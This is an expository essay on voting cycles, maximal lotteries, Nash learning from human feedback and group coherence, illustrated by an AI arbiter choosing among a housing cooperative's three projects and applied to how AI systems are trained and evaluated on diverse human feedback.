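Brandt and colleagues give one reason to prefer maximin when there are three options. Among rules that always elect a Condorcet winner and give the same result when every voter is duplicated, only maximin and its tie-breaking variants never let a voter get a better result by staying home.

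However, the rules that pick A can reject it when two groups merge, even if they pick it in each group separately. Suppose the cooperative joins a neighbouring building with 60 members, of whom 31 rank the projects A, C, B and 29 rank them C, A, B. A is the Condorcet winner in that building, so ranked pairs picks A, the insulation, in both groups. But among all 160 members, C beats A by 89 to 71 and B by 85 to 75, so C, the playground, wins. This cannot happen with the Borda count, because a project with the most points in each group also has the most points overall.

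### The Smith set

The Smith set is the smallest group of options in which each member beats every option outside the group. Many people would accept, as a minimum standard, that an arbiter may choose only from this set.

In the cooperative, the Smith set contains all three projects, so this standard excludes nothing. No single project qualifies, because each loses to one of the others. No pair qualifies either, because the project left out always beats one of the two. For example, A and B fail because C beats A. The standard is more useful when there are more options. If solar panels are added and everyone ranks them last, they fall outside the set, and an arbiter that chose them would be wrong under any of the four rules.

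The Smith set can still contain options that nobody should choose, such as the thinner insulation, which everyone ranks just below A. The thinner insulation beats B by 65 to 35, B beats C, and C beats A, so any set of options that beats everything outside it must include the thinner insulation.

### The maximal lottery

An arbiter can also draw the winner at random. A maximal lottery sets the probabilities so that no project beats the draw in expectation. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains this as a win rate. If we draw a project from the lottery and ask a random member to compare it with any fixed rival, the drawn project wins at least half the time. A comparison of a project with itself counts as half a win.

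Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the probabilities of the three projects. The draw's expected margin against each project must not be negative:

- Against A: 20*c* − 30*b* ≥ 0
- Against B: 30*a* − 50*c* ≥ 0
- Against C: 50*b* − 20*a* ≥ 0

Setting all three to zero gives *c* = 1.5*b* and *a* = 2.5*b*. Since the probabilities add up to 1, *a* is 0.5, *b* is 0.2 and *c* is 0.3.

| Rival | When the draw gives A | When it gives B | When it gives C | Expected margin |
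|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.2 × −30 = −6 | 0.3 × 20 = 6 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 × 30 = 15 | 0 | 0.3 × −50 = −15 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 × −20 = −10 | 0.2 × 50 = 10 | 0 | 0 |

In a cycle of three, each project's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. A gets the largest share because B beats C by 50, the largest of the three margins. C is the only project that beats A, and the more heavily C loses to B, the less C's win over A reduces A's share.

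The lottery always exists, and it is unique when the number of voters is odd. If there is a Condorcet winner, it gets probability 1. The thinner insulation gets probability 0, even though it belongs to the Smith set.

#### Small changes in the population

The lottery can change abruptly when a cycle ends. If nine of the 35 members who rank B, C, A swap their last two projects, C still beats A by 51 to 49, and the probabilities become 61 per cent for A, 2 per cent for B and 37 per cent for C. If two more of them swap, A becomes the Condorcet winner and its probability rises to 100 per cent, while that of C, the playground, falls to zero.

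Khalaf and colleagues consider this sensitivity a serious weakness for comparing language models. They took votes from LMArena, a site where people compare models' answers, and grouped them by the language of the prompt. The maximal lottery for all the votes put all the probability on one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did noticeably worse in some languages. They propose a robust lottery, which maximises the win rate in the group where that rate is lowest. It spread the probability over four models.

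For the cooperative, protecting the worst-served bloc means ignoring how many members each bloc has. Each bloc agrees internally, so the rival that does best against any lottery is the bloc's own favourite, and the bloc's win rate depends only on how likely the lottery is to pick that favourite. The robust lottery therefore gives each project a one-third chance, and would do so even if the blocs had 98 members, one member and one member. This may be right for groups that deserve equal protection, but it is hard to defend when each member is supposed to count equally.

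#### The 2026 characterisation

Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, show that two conditions are enough to single out maximal lotteries.

- Population-consistency: if two groups would each choose the same lottery, they also choose it when they merge.
- Composition-consistency: if some options are variants of one another, so that every voter ranks them side by side, the rule treats them as one option and then divides that option's probability as if only the variants were available.

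Under the second condition, adding a second quote for the insulation leaves the bicycle store at 20 per cent and the playground at 30 per cent. The two quotes share the remaining 50 per cent.

The theorem compares rules that also meet some weak background conditions. For example, doubling every bloc must not change the result, and adding one voter must be able to settle any tie between lotteries. Brandl and Brandt proved an earlier version with a colleague in 2016 for populations described only by percentages, and the new theorem covers groups with a definite number of voters. The new theorem requires an unlimited number of possible options. If the number is finite, other rules can also meet both main conditions.

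They also prove that no rule without randomness can both satisfy population-consistency and prevent near-copies from affecting the other options. For example, ranked pairs handles near-copies well, but it picked the insulation for each building separately and the playground for the two combined. The Borda count handles mergers well, but its winner changes from B to A when the thinner insulation is added.

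The theorem is a strong argument if a cooperative wants both properties, but a much weaker one if the cooperative will never merge with another group.

### Nash learning from human feedback

A developer can train a language model to behave like a maximal lottery. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) uses a preference model instead of a reward model. The preference model takes two answers and predicts how likely a random person is to prefer the first, so it can represent a cycle.

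They then look for a policy, meaning a way of answering, that no other policy beats on average:

π* = arg max over π of min over π′ of P(π preferred to π′)

We can think of this as a game in which two players each pick a policy, and the one whose answers people prefer wins. When both players pick π*, neither can do better by switching, so this pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) proves that π* is the maximal lottery, provided that people who are indifferent between two answers choose either with equal probability.

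In one experiment, researchers trained Gemma 2 2B, a small model, to name a favourite colour from 2,048 synthetic comparisons. The comparisons represented three equal groups whose rankings of red, green and blue produced a cyclic majority. After standard training with a reward model, the model always named the same colour, which happened to be green. After training by self-play, a form of Nash learning, it named each colour about a third of the time.

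This shows that the method can represent a balanced cycle, but an equal split is a weak test of the theorem because picking a colour uniformly at random, or copying a random person's favourite, would give the same result. The three methods would give different results with the cooperative's unequal margins.

Nash learning usually adds a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, which changes the equilibrium it aims for. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* calls the result a quantal response equilibrium, in which better answers are more likely but worse ones still have some probability.

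*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) and Munos and colleagues both note that the penalised game has exactly one such equilibrium. In the cooperative, if the reference model picks each project equally often and the penalty has a weight of 0.1, the target is about 44 per cent for A, 32 for B and 24 for C. These shares are closer to the members' first choices (40, 35 and 25) than to the maximal lottery.

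### Testing an arbiter that randomises on purpose

An arbiter that follows the maximal lottery perfectly still looks very unstable. It picks the same project in two runs of an identical prompt with probability 0.5² + 0.2² + 0.3² = 0.38, so the runs disagree 62 per cent of the time. That is about three times the rate of the least stable model in Du's repeat test.

The evaluator should instead compare how often the arbiter picks each project against the probabilities in the lottery it is supposed to follow. The cooperative has to state those probabilities in advance, because an evaluator who can choose them afterwards can excuse any instability.

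The simplest test uses only A's share. If the arbiter picks A one third of the time instead of the stated half, about 70 runs give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, and about 90 runs give a 90 per cent chance. In 70 runs, the evaluator expects 35 picks of A and rejects the stated lottery if there are 26 or fewer, or 44 or more.

A chi-square test uses all three shares:

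χ² = Σ (observed picks − expected picks)² ÷ expected picks

With three projects, a value above 5.99 is significant at the 5 per cent level. The table gives roughly how many runs this test needs for an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing the maximal lottery from other ways of choosing.

| How the arbiter chooses | A | B | C | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal lottery | 50% | 20% | 30% | – |
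| Picks a project uniformly at random | 33% | 33% | 33% | 65 |
| Picks a random member's favourite | 40% | 35% | 25% | 70 |
| Nash learning with the penalty above | 44% | 32% | 24% | 105 |

The penalised version of Nash learning differs so little from copying a random member's favourite that it would take about 1,400 runs to tell them apart.

The overall shares can be correct even when there is an order effect, so the evaluator should test each order separately. She should also include profiles with a Condorcet winner. In those profiles, the lottery gives the winning project a probability of 1, so any variation between runs is an error.

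Separating the calculation from the draw is safer. The arbiter can calculate the probabilities, which anyone can check. The members can then watch someone roll a ten-sided die, with five faces assigned to A, two to B and three to C.

### Four ways of acting

The cooperative can draw lots, use a fixed tie-break, keep the status quo or return the question to the members.

| Way of acting | Equal treatment | Predictability | Main opening for manipulation | Suits |
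|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing lots | Treats members and projects alike | Known odds, unknown result | Repeating the draw | Repeated decisions |
| Fixed tie-break | Depends on the rule | High | Choosing the rule late, or misreporting rankings | Decisions that must be final |
| Status quo | Favours those who want no change | High | Creating a cycle to block a change | Changes that are hard to undo |
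| Returning the question | Gives members the decision | Low | Controlling the next vote | One-off decisions with time to spare |

#### Drawing lots

The best argument for a lottery comes from the case where three blocs of equal size produce the cycle. Every project is in the same position, so no rule that treats all members alike and all projects alike can pick a single winner. The only even-handed choice is to give each project a one-third chance.

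A lottery also suits recurring decisions. If the cooperative had a similar budget every year and the members' rankings never changed, ranked pairs would choose A every year, and the 35 members who rank A last would always get their least favourite project. Over ten years, the lottery would pick A about five times, C three times and B twice. The members could also agree to rotate the projects in those proportions, which would remove the uncertainty.

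The case for the lottery is weaker for a single decision, because the guarantee holds only before the draw. Afterwards, a majority of 60, 65 or 75 members would prefer another project, depending on which project is drawn. That majority averages 65.5 members under the lottery, compared with 60 if the arbiter picks A.

The person who runs the draw can also cheat by repeating it, which a single public draw prevents. A secretary who wants the playground and can secretly run the arbiter up to three times has a 66 per cent chance of getting it.

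Members can still gain by misreporting their rankings, even by ranking their favourite lower. If five of the 40 members who rank A, B, C report B, A, C instead, A's probability rises from 50 to 56 per cent, and that of C, their last choice, falls from 30 to 22 per cent.

#### Using a fixed tie-break

A fixed rule gives the same answer every time, and anyone can check it. Schulze reports that more than 200 organisations use his method, including many housing cooperatives. A rule such as ranked pairs also treats all members and projects alike unless there is an exact tie. A tie-break such as "the cheapest project wins" is just as predictable but openly favours one project.

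These rules use all the rankings at once, so nobody can change the result by reordering the votes. Under the Borda count, someone who controls the list of options can still gain an advantage by adding a near-copy of an existing option, such as the thinner insulation. Ranked pairs and Schulze resist this tactic.

Neither type of rule prevents misreporting. Under ranked pairs, 16 of the 35 members who rank B, C, A can make C win by ranking it first, which gets them their second choice instead of their last. Under the Borda count, six of the 40 members who rank A, B, C can make A win by ranking B last. Allan Gibbard showed in the 1970s that a rule can fully remove the incentive to misreport only by giving up other reasonable properties. Choosing a random member's favourite removes the incentive, but would sometimes reject a Condorcet winner.

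#### Keeping the status quo

If no project beats both of the others, the cooperative could leave the money in the bank. This is a sensible precaution when a change is hard to reverse. But if every member would rather have any of the projects than none, leaving the money in the bank is the option all 100 rank last.

It also lets people who want nothing built gain by misreporting their preferences. In the version of the profile where eleven members have swapped C and A, the insulation (A) is the Condorcet winner, but it beats the playground (C) by only 51 to 49. Two of the members who prefer A to C could report the opposite, which would create a cycle and block the project.

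The cooperative can put the status quo on the ballot instead of assuming what members think of it. Debian, a software project that votes by the Schulze method, does this with a default option called "None of the above". But the default can become part of a cycle. Voss discusses a Debian-style example in which electing one option would override 24 voters who preferred the default to it, while electing its rival would override 28 others. He would override the smaller number, which is the principle behind maximin.

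The list of options can still affect the outcome. In Debian, a change to the constitution needs three times as many voters to rank it above "None of the above" as below it. A reader's comment on LWN's *Debian decides to allow secret votes* suggests that a separate option opposing secret votes helped the change pass, because some opponents ranked that option above the change but did not also rank "None of the above" above the change. This is one reader's interpretation, but it shows how a default option like "None of the above" can fail to block a change that many voters oppose.

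#### Returning the question to the members

The arbiter can report the three majorities and ask the members how to proceed. Du's experiment shows that models can do this reliably when users tell them to. The members may have information that the rankings leave out, such as how strongly they feel, or they may find a compromise. An older version of Debian's rules had a formal procedure for this, in which ballots included the option "Further Discussion". If that option won, the process went back to the start of the discussion period.

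Returning the question to the members takes time, and the second vote may produce the same cycle. Asking them to vote on a rule does not help once they know the rankings, because they can work out which project each rule selects. A vote between ranked pairs and the Borda count is then a vote between the insulation and the bicycle store, which the insulation wins by 65 to 35. If someone adds a rule that selects the playground, the three rules form the same cycle as the three projects.

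Whoever organises the next vote also gains influence, because the project that enters last wins. The arbiter should therefore give the members all three majorities together, without proposing an order of votes. Before they vote again, the members should also agree on what happens if the cycle persists.

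## When a group should be expected to be coherent

Suppose the cooperative hasn't started building, and its members vote once a year on whether to change the plan. Starting from the insulation (A), they would switch to the playground (C) by 60 votes to 40, then to the bicycle store (B) by 75 to 25, then back to the insulation by 65 to 35. Economists and philosophers have disagreed since the 1950s about whether a group that behaves like this is doing anything wrong. An evaluator who marks an arbiter down for following the same cycle takes a side in that dispute.

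### Arrow and Buchanan

In 1951 Arrow argued that a collective result must be a ranking to reflect rational choice. The economist James Buchanan replied in a 1954 article that Arrow had applied a property of individual choice to groups. Buchanan traced both voting and markets to a philosophy of individualism, which "presumes no social utility" (quoted in DBx, 2017, *Quotation of the Day*).

Buchanan gave the argument in more detail in *Individual Rationality in Social Choice*, a chapter of a 1962 book with Gordon Tullock, available on Econlib. The argument assumes that only individuals have goals and make choices. A group decision results from applying an agreed rule to their separate choices, so nobody should expect a series of such decisions to look like one person's choices. The argument does not justify every kind of incoherence, because the members still have to agree on the rule.

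Buchanan later suggested that cycles can be desirable. Econlib (2013) quotes him asking whether "a guaranteed rotation of outcomes" would be preferable to a majority that permanently imposes its will. If the cooperative's annual votes rotated, each bloc would get its first, second and last choice once every three years, whereas under ranked pairs the same 35 members would always get their last choice. But rotation protects a minority only if later votes can make up for earlier ones, and the supporters of the playground can't vote to get the money back once the cooperative has spent it on insulation.

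Arrow gave a different defence in the 1963 second edition of his book. He argued that if collective preferences are transitive, the outcome does not depend on the path the group takes to it. In the cooperative, where each project wins under some order of votes, whoever sets the order can choose the winner. This is a good answer to Buchanan because it relies on what happens to the members and doesn't assume that the group has a mind.

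Avoiding this problem may not require a collective ranking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Plott's analysis shows that only strict preferences have to be transitive. A group could be indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, yet prefer A to C. Allan Gibbard showed that if a group meets this weaker requirement and Arrow's other conditions, it must contain a set of people who can each veto any collective preference. The group prefers one option to another whenever everyone in that set does. An arbiter that treats the cooperative's 100 members alike would have to give each of them a veto. Since they don't agree unanimously on any pair, it would declare all three projects tied.

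The cooperative can also avoid the problem by using a rule such as ranked pairs, which doesn't require a sequence of votes. Arrow's second argument is therefore a good reason to fix a procedure in advance, but it is only weak evidence that the members share a ranking.

### Is there a popular will to report?

In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), William Riker drew the more radical conclusion that election results cannot show what the people want. He argued that a popular will would have to be coherent and could not depend on the voting rule. But reasonable rules give different results for the same preferences, majorities can be cyclic, and politicians can manipulate the agenda without anyone noticing. Riker still valued elections because they let voters remove officials.

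If Riker is right, the secretary's question about which project the members want has no answer, and an arbiter should refuse to give one. In *Democracy Defended* (2003), the political scientist Gerry Mackie re-examined the historical cases in which Riker had claimed to find cycles or manipulation, and argued that the evidence did not support those claims. He also argued that cycles are rare in practice. Barbaro and Kurella later found only one cycle in 253 national elections, which supports him, but the 17 per cent rate in small online polls suggests that a cooperative should be less confident of avoiding one.

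Mackie's reply doesn't help when a cycle occurs, as it does here. But Riker's conclusion still goes too far. Even without a collective ranking, 75 members prefer the bicycle store to the playground, and an arbiter can report this without claiming that the members have a single will.

The philosopher Jules Coleman and the political scientist John Ferejohn answered Riker differently in *Democracy and Social Choice* (1986). They considered the view that a vote is evidence about which option is right. On that view, a cycle shows that the evidence is imperfect, as conflicting testimony does, but not that no option is right. They also argued that Riker's reasoning undermines his own defence of elections. If election results are arbitrary, so is the removal of an official, and it is hard to see how the threat of removal would encourage good government.

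Their first reply depends on there being a right answer independent of the vote. There is one to whether the insulation will cut heating bills, and members who disagree about it could pool what they know instead of voting. But there may be no right answer to whether the cooperative should prefer a playground to a bicycle store.

### The discursive dilemma

Groups can also contradict themselves when they vote on statements instead of options. *Individual Rationality Needn’t Generalize to Rational Consensus* describes three judges who must decide whether a defendant broke a contract. Under the law, there was a breach if the contract forbade an act and the defendant did it.

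| | Did the contract forbid the act? | Did the defendant do it? | Was there a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. This is the discursive dilemma. If the court votes on the premises and derives the conclusion, the defendant loses, although two of the three judges think there was no breach. If it votes directly on the breach, the defendant wins, but the court cannot use its majorities on the premises to explain the verdict.

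An AI arbiter could easily make this mistake when it summarises opinions. Suppose members support the insulation if and only if they believe both that the building wastes heat and that the cooperative can afford the work. Forty members believe both, 35 believe only that the building wastes heat, and 25 believe only that the work is affordable. A model might write, "Most members think the building wastes heat and most think insulation is affordable, so the members support it." Although 75 members hold the first belief and 65 hold the second, only 40 support the insulation.

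The arithmetic is the same as in the cycle. Of 100 people, 75 accept the first premise, 65 accept the second and 60 reject the conclusion. These majorities again add up to 200, the most that 100 consistent people can produce.

As with cycles, enough agreement removes the problem. If all the judges had agreed that the contract forbade the act, each judge would have found a breach if and only if they thought the defendant had done it. The majority answers to those two questions would then have matched as well.

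Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that this difficulty extends beyond majority voting. For connected propositions like these, no procedure can do all of the following: accept every combination of consistent individual judgements, treat all people alike, apply the same standard to every proposition and always produce a complete and consistent set of collective judgements. A court can avoid the problem by treating premises and conclusions differently, but it must then decide which to give priority.

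### Groups that have to give reasons

List and Pettit argue that some groups should be coherent because of what they have to do. A court must justify its decisions and apply its reasoning to later cases. An awards panel must show how its choice follows from the published criteria. Members of a political movement may leave if its positions are inconsistent. Other people rely on what such groups state, which they can't do if a group asserts two premises and then denies the conclusion that follows from them.

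This argument avoids Buchanan's objection because the duty to be coherent comes from the group's role, not from any likeness to a person. But it applies only to groups with such a role. The cooperative's minutes can accurately record that 75 members accept one premise, 65 accept the other and 40 support the insulation. The cooperative needs a consistent set of reasons only if it has to defend a decision, for example to a council that is paying part of the cost.

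Even a court may be unable to meet this standard just by voting sincerely. Kornhauser and Sager (2004) note that each judge can hope that her own reasons support the outcome she favours, but that it may be logically impossible to reconcile the group's reasons with its outcomes.

Consistency doesn't guarantee path independence, either. A court could vote on one question at a time and let earlier answers bind later ones. If the three judges vote on the premises first, they have to find a breach. If they vote on the breach first, they reject it. A majority then accepts that the contract forbade the act, so the court must conclude that the defendant didn't do it, although two of the three judges believe he did. The court is consistent in both cases, so a tester who checked only for contradictions would miss that the order of the questions decides the case.

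### How consistent judges can make an inconsistent court

A group does not always become more coherent when its members do. *A Behavioral Arrow Theorem* (Miller and Rachmilevitch, 2012) gives a counterexample with three people. Alice ranks the options A, B, C and Bob ranks them C, A, B. Carol prefers A to C, C to B, and B to A, which is a cycle. When she notices the cycle, she reverses two of these preferences and adopts the ranking B, C, A.

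| Pair | Alice | Bob | Carol at first | Carol later | Majority at first | Majority later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | A | B | B | A | A |
| B and C | B | C | C | B | C | B |
| C and A | A | C | A | C | A | C |

The majority ranking is at first A, C, B. After Carol corrects herself, all three people are consistent, but the majority preference is cyclic. The same thing could happen in the cooperative, whose three blocs hold the same rankings as Alice, Bob and the corrected Carol. If the 35 members who rank B, C, A had started with Carol's original cycle, A would have been the Condorcet winner.

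If Carol had instead reversed only one of her three preferences, no matter which, both she and the majority would have become consistent. The example shows that fixing individual inconsistencies can harm the group, but gives no reason to expect that it usually will.

Miller and Rachmilevitch prove that the problem extends beyond majority voting. They require that the collective preference not become less rational when individuals become more rational. No procedure can meet this condition together with Arrow's unrestricted domain, weak Pareto, independence and non-dictatorship. Their published version, *Inconsistency on Multimember Courts* (2024), applies the result to appeal courts and argues that making judges more consistent could make the courts less consistent.

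The theorem is closer to Arrow's than it looks. The 2012 paper shows that, given weak Pareto, independence and non-dictatorship, the new condition is equivalent to requiring the group to be consistent whenever all its members are. A court can therefore avoid the theorem's conclusion by giving up independence. For example, it could rank the options by the total number of pairwise preferences in their favour, which always gives a ranking, perhaps with ties.

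The result matters for systems that ask a panel of models and take the majority answer. A developer who trains each model to avoid cycles may find more cycles in the panel's verdicts. The developer has to test the panel as a whole, because the models' individual consistency scores do not determine how consistent the panel will be.

### The money-pump argument

Miller and Rachmilevitch also mention that a group may become easier to exploit as its members become harder to exploit. The standard example of exploitation is a money pump, in which a chooser with cyclic preferences pays for a series of swaps and ends up with what it started with.

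Suppose the cooperative has ordered the insulation, and an AI arbiter manages the order. A contractor offers to switch the order to the playground for €10 per member. The arbiter accepts because 60 members prefer the playground and the fee is too small to change anyone's mind. It then accepts a switch to the bicycle store, which 75 members prefer to the playground, and a switch back to the insulation, which 65 prefer to the bicycle store, each for another €10 per member. The cooperative has its original order back, but each member has paid €30, and all 100 would rather have kept the insulation and the money.

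This is a serious problem for Buchanan's position, because the loss falls on individuals, and he recognises only individuals' preferences. But the argument works only if several assumptions are all true.

- The arbiter acts more than once on the same preferences.
- It can reverse each choice, at a price the majority is willing to pay.
- It decides each offer by the majority on that pair, ignoring past and future offers.

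The last assumption is the easiest to reject. If the arbiter could predict the contractor's three offers, it could work backwards from the last one. Accepting the bicycle store would lead back to the insulation, and 60 members prefer the playground to the insulation, so the arbiter would refuse the second offer and keep the playground, paying one fee instead of three. An arbiter could also refuse to return to a project it had already given up, which would stop the pump at the bicycle store after two fees. Neither method works against every series of offers. In 2000 the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz described a pump that works even against a chooser with foresight, if the seller keeps repeating the offers.

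A fixed rule is a simpler protection. If the cooperative has adopted ranked pairs, the arbiter chooses the insulation from the three projects and refuses the first offer, even though 60 members would accept it. The money pump is therefore a good reason to give an arbiter a complete rule when it makes repeated, reversible choices, but a weak one when the cooperative spends its money once and cannot undo the decision.

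The argument does not apply to descriptions, because an arbiter that only reports the three majorities trades nothing. If someone offered it a bet on each result, it would win all three, whereas an arbiter that believed the ranking A, B, C would lose the bet on A and C. The argument applies to reports only if another program acts automatically on each reported majority, for example by changing the order. The two programs then make choices together, and a contractor could exploit them even though every report was true.

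### Inconsistent feedback in AI alignment

Developers who train a model on many people's judgements face the same dispute. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) raises the worry that diverse feedback will lead to inconsistent behaviour, including cyclic preferences and logically inconsistent conclusions, and argues that social choice theory provides tools for preventing this.

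One of their examples shows how much the choice of tool matters. Of 23 voters, four rank the options A, B, C; four rank A, C, B; nine rank B, C, A; four rank C, A, B; and two rank C, B, A. The majorities form a cycle, since A beats B 12 to 11, B beats C 13 to 10, and C beats A 15 to 8.

| Rule | Ranking | Why the first option wins |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | C, B, A | C has 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A |
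| Instant runoff | A, B, C | C has the fewest first places and drops out, then A beats B |
| Ranked pairs | B, C, A | The smallest majority, A over B, is dropped |

Each option wins under one of the three rules. All three give a coherent ranking, so requiring coherence doesn't narrow the choice between them. An arbiter that reports "the group's ranking" here without naming a rule could be reporting any of the three.

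Training with a reward model also imposes a ranking, but without stating a rule. Conitzer and colleagues propose having a jury rank the responses to each prompt, then combining the rankings with an explicitly chosen rule before training. The jury would still disagree, but outsiders could see which rule had settled the disagreement and argue for another.

The group may also not need a single answer. Conitzer and colleagues compare AI systems to restaurants, where people with different tastes can split up instead of forcing a minority to eat somewhere it dislikes. Different groups could have their own models, or one model could list several typical answers. They warn that separate systems could divide people unnecessarily and come into conflict, and that a government may need one system for everybody. The cooperative's members can't split up because they share one budget.

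*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a later survey, supports this programme but questions its reach. It reviews results proving that common training methods violate conditions that social choice theorists consider desirable, but also argues that treating alignment purely as a classical social choice problem misses distinctive features of learning from feedback. The survey describes alignment as a search for fair principles for including the values people actually hold. If that is the aim, having a procedure that is consistent and open to challenge matters more than whether the population has a ranking.

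Another objection is that voting would be unnecessary if an AI system could measure how much each person would gain from each option. Adding up the gains would avoid cycles, but somebody would still have to choose how to compare one person's gain with another's, and that choice can determine the result.

### Which kinds of incoherence are defects

The dispute affects fewer verdicts than one might expect, because it is mostly about what a group should do, not what is true of its members. In the table, "disputed" marks the cells where the positions above conflict.

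| What the arbiter does | Description task | Choice task |
|---|---|---|
| Changes its verdict after a surface change, beyond the repeat baseline | Defect | Defect |
| Produces a cycle where the majority relation has none | Defect | Defect, unless it comes from a declared lottery |
| Reports a true cycle, or follows it from pair to pair | Faithful | Disputed |
| Gives a ranking over a true cycle without naming a rule | Defect | Disputed |
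| Gives a ranking over a true cycle and labels it as the product of an adopted rule | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Switches between rules without explanation | Defect | Defect |
| Accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion, as the majorities do | Faithful | Disputed |

A surface change, such as reordering a list, leaves the preferences and the question the same, so if it systematically changes the verdict, that is a defect whatever the population prefers. Buchanan's argument doesn't justify it, because he defends the results of members' choices under an agreed rule, and the order of a list is neither a member's choice nor an agreed rule. Unexplained changes of rule are defects for the same reason, even if each rule would be defensible on its own. In a description task, an arbiter may report results under several rules if it names each one.

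Naming the rule that produced a ranking makes the ranking acceptable even to Riker. "Ranked pairs gives A, B, C" describes a rule's output on 100 rankings, so it is true whether or not a popular will exists. It would be false to report the same result as "Members prefer A, then B, then C", because 60 members prefer C to A.

Arrow treats following a true cycle from pair to pair as a fault, because the outcome then depends on the order of the choices. Buchanan would accept it if the members had agreed to vote that way. The money-pump argument supports Arrow's view when the choices are repeated and reversible, but it hardly applies when the cooperative chooses only once.

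An arbiter that silently applies the ranking A, B, C to every choice meets Arrow's requirement of collective rationality, because its choices are transitive and don't depend on the path. But it fails Buchanan's account, which requires only that the members agree to the rule, because they never did. An evaluator who looked only at whether the choices were consistent would give this arbiter a perfect score.

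According to List and Pettit, the last row depends on the purpose of the arbiter's choice. If it drafts a court's judgment, it must not commit the court to accepting two premises while rejecting the conclusion that follows from them. If it only carries out a vote, it can follow the majority on the conclusion without giving reasons. The cooperative can settle all three disputed cells before a test by writing down which rule the arbiter must follow, whether it may revise earlier choices, and whether it has to justify them.
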